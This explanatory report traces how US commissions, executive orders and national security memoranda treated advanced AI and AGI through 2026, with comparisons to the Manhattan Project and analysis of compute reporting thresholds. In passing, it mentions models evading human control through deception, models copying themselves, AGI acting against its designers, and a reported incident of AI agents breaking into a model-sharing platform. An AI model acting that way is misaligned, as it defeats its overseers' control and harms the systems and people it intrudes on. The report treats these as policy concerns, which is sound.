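# How far the US government had recognised the stakes of AGI by the end of 2026

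## What it means for a government to recognise the stakes of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, the leading ones American, are trying to build it. Since 2021, US officials have variously described advanced AI in commission reports, presidential orders, defence laws and strategies as a field of technological competition, a hazard, an industry and a military tool. Some people inside and outside government hold a stronger view, that the first state to have AGI would gain a lead no rival could ever close. How close the US government had come to that view by December 2026 depends on what officials believed and what they did about it. Assessing this requires defining a few terms and distinguishing what officials believed from what they merely said.

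### AGI, frontier models and decisive assets

Official definitions of AGI differ, and some documents give none. Specialists' definitions vary too. Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks. That is a lower bar than "nearly all", and someone could argue that existing models already meet it. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mostly add that the system must work with some autonomy. RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, so a government that waits for a clear signal that AGI has arrived may never get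 one.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is defined by comparison with other models, not with people, so frontier models exist whether or not AGI does. An official can therefore write rules about a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, without having a view on AGI.

A decisive strategic asset gives the first state to hold it an advantage its rivals could not recover from. Most major military technologies do not do this. Radar was very important in the Second World War, but Britain, Germany and the United States all had it, and each side found ways to jam or evade the other's sets. Mitre concluded from the history of military innovation that states usually gain more from adopting a new technology well than from achieving the breakthrough first, but a decisive asset would be an exception.

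In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher bar, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. A state could hold a decisive asset without dominating anyone, so long as its rivals could never catch up. Readers disagreed about whether the atomic bomb would have met Bostrom's definition. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. That argument has no resolution, but a rival could recover from the American lead as the United States actually used it, since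 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Mitre sorted the ways AGI could affect national security into five problems, not all of which treat AGI as an asset. The one that comes closest is the "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a large first-mover advantage. His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that one strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. He also described a slower "systemic shift", in which militaries adopt AGI at scale and this changes the balance between forces that hide and forces that search, between precision and mass, and between centralised and decentralised command. In such a shift, the state that adopts AGI best gains most, much as with ordinary technology.

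His other three problems are dangers. AGI might guide people without expertise through making a dangerous weapon. It might act on its own, beyond human control and against its designers' intentions. The pursuit of AGI might also cause a war, if states misjudged how close a rival was to building it. An official who worries about these problems thinks AGI matters a great deal, but may not see it as a prize.

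Scholars disagree about whether a wonder weapon is possible. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because no state could test a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. In his view, even a state with a vast AGI-driven lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, pointed out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and treat a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage as a serious risk to the United States. An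 official who declined to call AGI decisive might have failed to recognise the stakes or might have agreed with Fearon, and outsiders could not tell which unless the official gave reasons.

### Who speaks for the US government

No one person recognises the stakes of AGI on behalf of the whole US government. The president directs the agencies, Congress makes the laws and provides the money, and advisory bodies make recommendations to both. Some of their documents are much more binding than others.

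| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Binds agencies and, where the text covers them, companies. Only Congress can repeal it. |
| Executive order | The president | Binds federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or a statute provides. A later president can revoke it. |
| National security memorandum | The president | Directs defence, intelligence and related agencies, with much the same force as an executive order. Some or all of it may be secret. |
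| Strategy or action plan | The White House or a department | Sets out aims. Agencies usually need an order, a rule or a budget to carry them out. |
| Commission report | An advisory body, often one that Congress created | Advice only. |
| An official's remark | Anyone from the president down | No legal force, though it is evidence of what the speaker thinks. |

The most important statute in this history is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. It authorises spending, but separate appropriations acts provide the money, so even a clear instruction in the NDAA can go unfunded.

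An executive order can impose duties on private firms only where Congress has given the president the power to do so, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies that trained very large models to share the results of safety tests with the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies and require them to put government orders first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) described the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A commission report has less legal force than an executive order. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that advises Congress, called in 2024 for a race to AGI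 modelled on the Manhattan Project, nobody had a legal duty to respond.

### Five tests of recognition

"Recognising the stakes" could mean almost anything from a mention in a speech to a crash programme. It helps to ask five separate questions.

1. Named: do officials write about AGI in an official document, or at least describe it plainly?
2. Studied: has the government given anyone the job of finding out about it?
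3. Ranked: do officials place it among their top priorities, ahead of other claims on the same people and money?
4. Called decisive: do officials write that the first state to have it would gain a lead its rivals could not recover from?
5. Matched: do they commit money, or take control, on a scale that fits the belief?

A government can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. Congress may order a study of AGI because it has not made up its mind. A government may call AI decisive for the century in a strategy that never mentions AGI, and mean only that AI will matter a lot. It might also spend heavily on AI for growth or jobs, so the test of commitment has to cover more than the budget. Officials who thought AGI decisive would presumably also guard it from theft and think hard before selling a rival the means to build it.

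### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

The bomb is a well-documented case of a government coming round to this kind of belief, and it took about three years.

Officials heard early that an atomic bomb might be possible. In March 1939, weeks after physicists announced the splitting of the uranium atom, a Columbia University professor arranged a meeting between the Navy and the physicist Enrico Fermi, and the Navy asked Fermi to keep it informed. Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, then wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates the letter to 2 August 1939, but Roosevelt did not hear its contents until the economist Alexander Sachs briefed him on 11 October. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the department's official history, Roosevelt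 was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October and mentioned an atomic bomb by name in its report of 1 November.

In 1940 and 1941, the US government put little effort into studying the atomic bomb. The first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for materials, and by that November the researchers had spent about $3,200 of it on graphite and cadmium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account by Smyth, lists sixteen projects approved by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in all. By the same date, the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. This difference in funding was more reasonable than it looks now, because radar was certain to be useful, while Fermi saw "little likelihood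 of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led a National Academy of Sciences committee on uranium, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that if the chain reaction could be produced and controlled, it "may rapidly become a determining factor in warfare". He added that the first nation to master it would have an advantage that grew as the applications multiplied, which is close to the modern idea of a decisive asset. The government responded in July with $267,000. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, had wanted evidence that uranium would be useful in a war the country might soon enter, and the committee expected no bomb before 1945.

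A British report changed Bush's mind. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists advising the British government, judged that a uranium bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It estimated that each bomb would need about 25 pounds of active material, that a plant would cost £5 million, and that material for the first weapon could be ready by the end of 1943. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and the president told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported again, this time with its own estimates of critical mass and cost, and concluded that fission bombs "should become of decisive importance". Strong language of this kind had been available since May, but larger sums followed only once Bush could show the president a quantity, a price and a date.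 Nobody has been able to calculate the equivalent of a critical mass for AGI.

The atomic bomb project became a top priority when the US entered the war. Smyth records that on 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Bush's deputy James Conant told the project's scientists that the new policy was an all-out effort. In March 1942, Bush reported that the subject was more important than he had believed the previous autumn, and admitted that he had no idea how far the enemy had got (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Roosevelt replied two days later that the work should be pushed and that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

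The date of the commitment is harder to determine. The Department of Energy's timeline dates the approval of production to 19 January 1942, which matches a handwritten "OK" from Roosevelt. But Reed, a physicist who went through the microfilmed files, found that the month on the note could as easily be "Jun" as "Jan", and that the note was filed beside a plan from June. Other historians date the fundamental decision to the meeting of 9 October 1941. Gosling thinks that no single decision created the project.

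Spending shows more clearly when the government made a commitment that matched the belief. The contracts that Bush listed for the president in March 1942 add up to about $2.6 million. The June plan, which Roosevelt approved, came to $85 million, nearly three hundred times everything the government had approved up to the previous November. On 13 August the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build the bomb, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved a programme that Bush had estimated would cost $500 million. The summer of 1942 is therefore the best date for the commitment, a little over a year after Compton's committee first put the belief in writing.

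### Hard cases

Presidents use superlatives freely, and calling AI the most important technology in history commits a president to nothing. Roosevelt, by contrast, advanced the atomic bomb project through private notes of a few lines, none of which made grand claims about it. A superlative is still some evidence that a president considers AI a priority, and it is stronger evidence in a signed order than at a rally. It shows a belief that AGI would be a decisive asset only if the president also says what the advantage is and why a rival could not recover from it.

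The history of the atomic bomb suggests that one official's belief in the stakes of AGI should count as government policy once officials who don't share it have to act on it. Early in 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence was sure that the uranium work was going too slowly, and he campaigned for more. Bush made him an adviser to the Uranium Committee, and he got money for plutonium research at his own university and for a colleague's equipment in Minnesota, but the country did not yet have a bomb programme. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, the new head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the right to use the government's highest priority rating, AAA. According to a Department of Energy account, he wrote the letter himself, took it to the reluctant head of the War Production Board, and got him to sign by threatening to go to Roosevelt. Groves was no more convinced than Lawrence had been,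 but by then the president was behind the project, so officials who did not share Groves's view had to act on it anyway.

Secrecy is the hardest case because it can make a government look less convinced than it is. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Manhattan District's history, explains that officials kept the project's overall priority rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. In July 1942 that rating was AA-3, well below the highest rating. The project could issue AAA ratings for particular orders when it needed to, but anyone who judged by the overall rating would have taken the project for ordinary construction.

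Large secrets leave traces. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals, and wrote to Stalin that the West must be working on a bomb. A secret AGI programme would probably be harder to hide than the bomb was, because it would need chips, electricity and researchers, most of whom now work for companies. An intelligence assessment or a classified annex to a memorandum is smaller and could stay secret for decades. The public record can therefore show that officials had recognised the stakes, but a lack of public evidence would not prove that they had failed to.

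Timing matters more when private companies build the technology. Mitre noted that AGI is "not being developed by government", and companies may reach it before officials have decided what they think. Roosevelt could take three years because only the state could pay for a bomb, but if a government recognises the stakes of AGI late, a company may already have trained the model, sold access to it or lost it to theft.

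The main documents in which US officials set out their views are these:

- March 2021: the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body
- October 2023: Biden's Executive Order 14110
- October 2024: NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum on AI
- November 2024: the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission
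- July 2025: the Trump administration's AI Action Plan
- December 2025: the NDAA for the 2026 fiscal year
- June 2026: Trump's executive order on frontier models and his national security memorandum, NSPM-11
- Autumn 2026: the order, accord and task force that go by the name "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for all AI

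## AI as a contest for technological leadership: the 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND. Some of the commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing to the government, and the commission recommended that the government buy more of it. The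 commissioners approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), and it went to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021.

### What the commission argued

Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, opened the report by saying that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The worry about defence was that hostile states, criminals and terrorists had begun to use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap drones, and that people could not respond fast enough without AI of their own. The competitor was China. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that China could pass the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War.

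The commission wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, this meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood software, faster purchasing and new ideas about how to fight. None of this required inventing a particular AI system. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the commission expected many of AI's most important effects to come from applying existing algorithms, some more than a decade old.

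The main recommendations came with large sums. Defense One (2021) called the research figures the boldest yet in a growing chorus of such appeals.

| Recommendation | Sum or target |
|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research and development | Double every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Defence AI research and development | At least $8 billion a year |
| Federal research and development in all sciences | 1% of GDP |
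| Chip factories in the United States | About $35 billion |
| Advanced chips | Stay at least two generations ahead of China |
| Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House | Led by the vice president |
| Technical talent | A Digital Service Academy, a civilian reserve corps and easier immigration for skilled people |

The commission asked for funding to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022 and a sixteenfold increase in four years. Schmidt and Work put the total for federal AI research at $40 billion, called it "a modest down payment", and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. To show that the country could afford this, they pointed to the Interstate Highway System, for which President Eisenhower and Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

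The comparison with a highway network fits the commissioners' view of AI. Such a network takes decades to build and gradually benefits the whole economy, but finishing it first doesn't win a country a war. The commissioners also wrote that the AI race was unlike the race to the moon. One reason given in the January draft is that Soviet and American engineers had worked separately, while American and Chinese researchers shared projects, staff and supply chains.

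### Where AGI appears

Neither the opening letter nor the executive summary of NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions AGI. None of the sixteen chapters listed is about AGI, and none of the recommendations in the executive summary depends on anyone building it. Congress had nevertheless given the commission a definition of AI broad enough to include AGI, since the law covered any system "designed to think or act like a human".

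*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a background chapter from NSCAI, ends its list of research frontiers with an item headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The earlier items are human-AI teamwork, new ways of learning, chips for small devices and common-sense reasoning. According to the opening of that last item, AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies", unlike people.

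In the January draft this item is a single paragraph. It uses the term AGI once, as some researchers' name for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. The commission noted a debate over whether more general AI would need specific breakthroughs or would come by steady progress, and expected an enormous economic, social and security impact if anyone achieved it. It described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the United States should still study the goal and work towards it. As evidence that some people were already trying, the commission cited two web articles in a footnote, one of them titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI".

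Many AI researchers would have agreed with "decades" in early 2021, and the commissioners did follow the research. In the same chapter, they cite the paper on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced the year before, and concede that few people five years earlier would have predicted text so close to human prose. They had just written that forecasting AI was difficult, so they might have hedged a little more about AGI. But it would have been strange to bring Congress a plan for AGI at the time, and doing so might have reduced support for their other recommendations.

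### A lead that a rival can overtake

The commission saw AI as a broad technology, used throughout the economy and the armed forces, in which a state could lead or lag. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* describes it as "a new pillar of strategic competition" and predicts that world leadership will go to the nation with the most resilient and productive economic base. The stakes are high on this view too, because a state that fell behind could lose its military edge and much of its influence abroad. But such a lead need not be decisive, and the commission's own work contains most of the reasons.

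The commissioners believed that the lead could change hands. They judged China to be already a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. If China could overtake the United States, the United States could presumably overtake China later. The target of staying two generations ahead in chips follows the same logic, because a country can only keep that lead by continuing to advance as its rival reaches today's frontier within a few years.

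AI also spreads easily. According to the draft, many security applications need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise", with hardware that anyone can buy and algorithms that are often public. But getting large organisations to use them is what the draft calls "a slog even after the science is settled". If so, the advantage goes to whoever adopts AI well, much as Mitre found with earlier military technologies, and a slow adopter can reform and catch up.

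Some passages suggest otherwise. The commissioners ended the executive summary by saying that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which is similar to what Compton's committee wrote about uranium in May 1941. The draft also describes a mechanism, in which a digital platform with more users collects more data, uses it to improve its algorithms, and so attracts still more users, until a few firms dominate. If those firms were Chinese, China would have leverage over every country that relied on them.

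That sort of dominance could last a long time, but it is a commercial monopoly, and a government that fears a foreign platform can ban it or fund an alternative. The commission never argued that rivals would be unable to catch up with the first mover. Several of its remedies, such as better schools and a new academy for government technologists, would have taken a decade or more to produce results, which suits a long contest better than a race to a single invention.

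### What the government took up

The government acted most fully on chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided a tax credit for chip factories in the United States and $39 billion in direct incentives, slightly more than the commission had proposed. The commission was not the only influence on the act. A shortage of chips had already been holding up car production, and members of Congress wanted the jobs that chip factories would bring to their states.

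In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, the kind of coordination among allies that the commission had wanted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went further than the commission in September 2022, when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. He was still talking about a lead that the country would have to maintain.

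The commission had also asked the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden and President Xi of China jointly affirmed the need for human control over that decision in November 2024.

Research funding did not reach the level the commission wanted. In May 2024, two years before the deadline, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was still urging Congress to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", and suggested emergency appropriations to close the gap. Neither the Technology Competitiveness Council nor the Digital Service Academy existed when Biden left office in January 2025. Whether the Pentagon was AI-ready by 2025 is harder to judge, because the commission defined readiness as a list of reforms and set no threshold for meeting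 it.

Congress therefore funded the part of the programme that had the most reasons behind it besides AI, and was much slower to fund the part that was only about AI. This is roughly what one would expect from a government that thought AI was important but did not think the country's position depended on it.

### The same circle in January 2025

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to carry on its work. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, went with him to run it. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote that many of the team had been tracking AGI since their early days at the commission. Since the staff already knew the idea, the commission probably said little about AGI in 2021 because of a judgement about timing.

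By January 2025 they had changed their minds about the timing. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* is about AGI from its first line, and it predicted "the next level of AGI" that same year. SCSP was using a scale from Google DeepMind researchers, on which AGI arrives by degrees and the chatbots of 2023 already count as "emerging" AGI, so the prediction is weaker than it sounds. SCSP acknowledged that "virtuoso" levels, where a system outperforms nearly all skilled adults, had not arrived. Even so, they now wanted the incoming president to organise his government around breakthroughs they had put decades away in 2021.

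SCSP proposed several "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project, two months after the China commission had asked Congress for one. A steering committee, modelled on the National Defense Research Committee that Vannevar Bush led in 1940, would report directly to the president for six months. A general would run a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. SCSP also asked for a team of technology strategists under the vice president, a smaller version of the council that the 2021 commission had wanted.

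Other proposals treated AGI much more like a weapon than anything in the 2021 executive summary did. SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had turned against the United States. It also wanted officials working to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to take on AGI. It proposed extending export controls to source code and training data, and writing new rules to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Under the heading "The Nationalization Issue", SCSP asked the government to decide what roles it and companies should have in building AGI, but did not recommend an answer.

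The underlying idea had changed less than the proposals. SCSP called AGI "the next general purpose technology", following machines, electricity and computers, all of which every industrial country eventually adopted. SCSP ended the memo by promising that the United States could "secure dominance for the next century", which comes close to calling AGI decisive, but it never explained why China could not build its own AGI a little later. It warned of "ceding leadership to China over time", which is the commission's old worry almost unchanged, and its plan to defend against hostile AGI assumes that somebody else will have it. In the near term, Washington put more weight on the economic side of this thinking, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about industrial dominance.

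SCSP also called its programmes affordable without giving a total cost. Unlike Bush in 1941, it could offer only a date, and its sources for that date were a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari himself. The memo would have done little to persuade a president who was not already convinced.

On the five tests, the 2021 commission did not recognise the stakes of AGI. It mentioned AGI in passing and favoured research on it, but its main recommendations gave nobody the job of studying it. It ranked AI as a whole near the top of the national agenda, but stopped short of calling even AI as a whole decisive. It proposed large sums, but for research, chips and training in general, and the government supplied only some of the money. SCSP's memo goes much further on naming, ranking and commitment, and comes close to describing AGI as a decisive asset. But its writers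 were private citizens by then, so the memo is evidence of what officials were hearing, not of what they believed.

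## Advanced AI as a hazard to watch and a capability to guard: the Biden directives of 2023 and 2024

The 2021 commission had wanted the government to spend more on AI in general. By October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and officials had specific models to worry about. In the order, Biden treated the most capable models mainly as a danger to watch. A year later, in his national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25), he treated them mainly as an American advantage to use and protect.

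### Executive Order 14110

Biden opened the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), by writing that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He then listed mostly familiar perils, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and put national security last. Much of the order deals with workers, consumers and privacy. The section on safety and security is the part that bears on AGI, and it relies on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model".

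A model had to meet five conditions to belong to it:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts instead of relying on labels that people have added.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

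Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to the problem Mitre later described of an AGI that acts against its designers' intentions. A model with safeguards still met the definition, presumably because a user or a thief might remove them.

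This definition does not compare a model with a person. An AGI would almost certainly have met it, but so would a much narrower system that was good at designing viruses. The order's definitions and safety rules do not mention AGI, and officials could apply them without deciding whether AGI was possible.

Biden then used the Defense Production Act to require ongoing reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the requirement. Companies had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers; who owned and held the model's weights, and how the weights were protected; and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until the government's standards agency had written guidance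 on such tests, companies had to report whatever they had already found about biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Biden made mild use of a strong law, asking only for information. The reporting rule gave officials no power to stop a model's training or release, even if the company reported that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

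Biden also used a separate emergency power to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. This was the closest the order came to saying that a rival should not have the best models, although it too would only have produced reports.

### The thresholds

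Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the drafters based the reporting rule on the amount of computation used in training, which a company could know in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the Federal Register text applied the rule to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

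Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including each one's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network carrying more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about the combined capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, at the precision developers then commonly used for training.

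A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could complete a training run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. At its theoretical maximum speed, it would need 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. No cluster reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, a reasonable figure for a well-managed run, the same training takes 29 days.

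| Size of training run | Time at the theoretical maximum | Time at 40% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations (the threshold for biological models) | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ operations | 28 hours | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ operations (the general threshold) | 11.6 days | 29 days |

Anyone with a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month, so officials who knew where the clusters were would know where to look for such models. A cluster a tenth of the size would need about 290 days at 40% of its maximum capacity, and its owner would have to report the model but not the cluster. A company could also avoid reporting a cluster by splitting its chips between two sites and staying under the limit at each.

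By most outside estimates, no model in use in October 2023 had crossed 10²⁶. The drafters were aiming at the next generation.

### How the 10²⁶ rule would have worked in 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided an unexpected test of the rule three years later. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted his remark that many had used "considerably less" and added that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

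If the order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its models that year, even though they were far more capable than any that existed when Biden signed the order. The threshold was meant to cover the most dangerous future models, but it would have missed models more dangerous than those its drafters had in mind.

The reason is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Suppose each year's improvements let them reach a given level of ability with a third of the operations. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would then need about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, one twenty-seventh as many. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would make up for only about two years of such progress.

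Anthropic wanted a cut of that size anyway. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that company co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, although it expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model could do and how fast AI was speeding up research. As an example of what a rule based only on 10²⁶ would miss, he cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

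In the rule's defence, a reply to backslashN pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If so, the order would have caught the models that mattered most. Owners of big clusters would also have had to report those clusters, whatever they trained there. And the drafters had expected the number to go out of date, since they told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, but it kept 10²⁶ and never made the rule final.

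Kaplan's figures also bear on whether a lead in AI could last. If a company can build a frontier model with less computation than outsiders had assumed, a rival who learns its methods needs fewer chips to catch up. backslashN drew the related conclusion that it may already be too late for international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. On this view, the asset to protect is the knowledge of how to train a model, along with the resulting weights. Biden gave more attention to both in his second directive.

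### NSM-25

Biden's 2023 directive called for the second, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before publication, officials said Biden wanted to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building safeguards for the government's own use of AI. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It also has a classified annex, part of which is about countering rivals' use of AI.

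NSM-25 dropped computation from its definition of a frontier AI model, which became "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by well-known public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. This definition doesn't go out of date as models improve. It is too vague for a company to tell whether it has a legal duty, but that didn't matter because NSM-25 placed no duties on companies.

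NSM-25 does not use the term AGI either, but it forecasts that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The White House attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, more investment and more data, and said the trend showed "little sign of abating". That trend would lead to AGI if it continued far enough, but NSM-25 does not project it that far and gives no date or end point.

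The opening section of the 2024 memorandum says that American security institutions pioneered technologies "to gain a decisive edge", and gives radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion as examples. These are poor examples of a decisive strategic asset, since rivals had or later built their own versions of all three. The list omits the atomic bomb, the obvious example of a weapon that might have been decisive. "Decisive" seems to have meant a valuable lead in a continuing contest, much as it would have for the 2021 commission.

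The longest set of instructions is about getting agencies to use AI. The defence and intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a working group on buying it, and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. They were to share general-purpose systems where they could, instead of each commissioning its own narrow tools. Each agency covered by the memorandum would have a chief AI officer, a governance board and a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses. A companion framework would prohibit some uses. The Department of Energy would run a pilot project on training at frontier scale, but Biden did not tell anyone to build a frontier model for the government.

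Biden also declared that bringing in skilled foreigners to work on AI was a national security priority, and told his staff to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. According to *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the memorandum put heavy emphasis on computing resources because frontier models need orders of magnitude more of them than earlier AI did.

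### Protecting the companies from spies

The White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances for their own use through research partnerships, investments, insiders and cyber espionage. It introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for what they would most want, which was information that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use a model. The main example was a trained model's weights. The committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose such artifacts or the techniques behind them.

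Intelligence agencies had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreigners might disrupt or compromise them. National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes, so that spies and analysts would pay more attention to threats against AI companies.

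When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum, he said it made protecting the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", with more people and money for the work (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan, 2024). The public text is weaker, ordering a review and recommendations. The classified annex may have gone further, or Sullivan may have been describing the outcome he expected.

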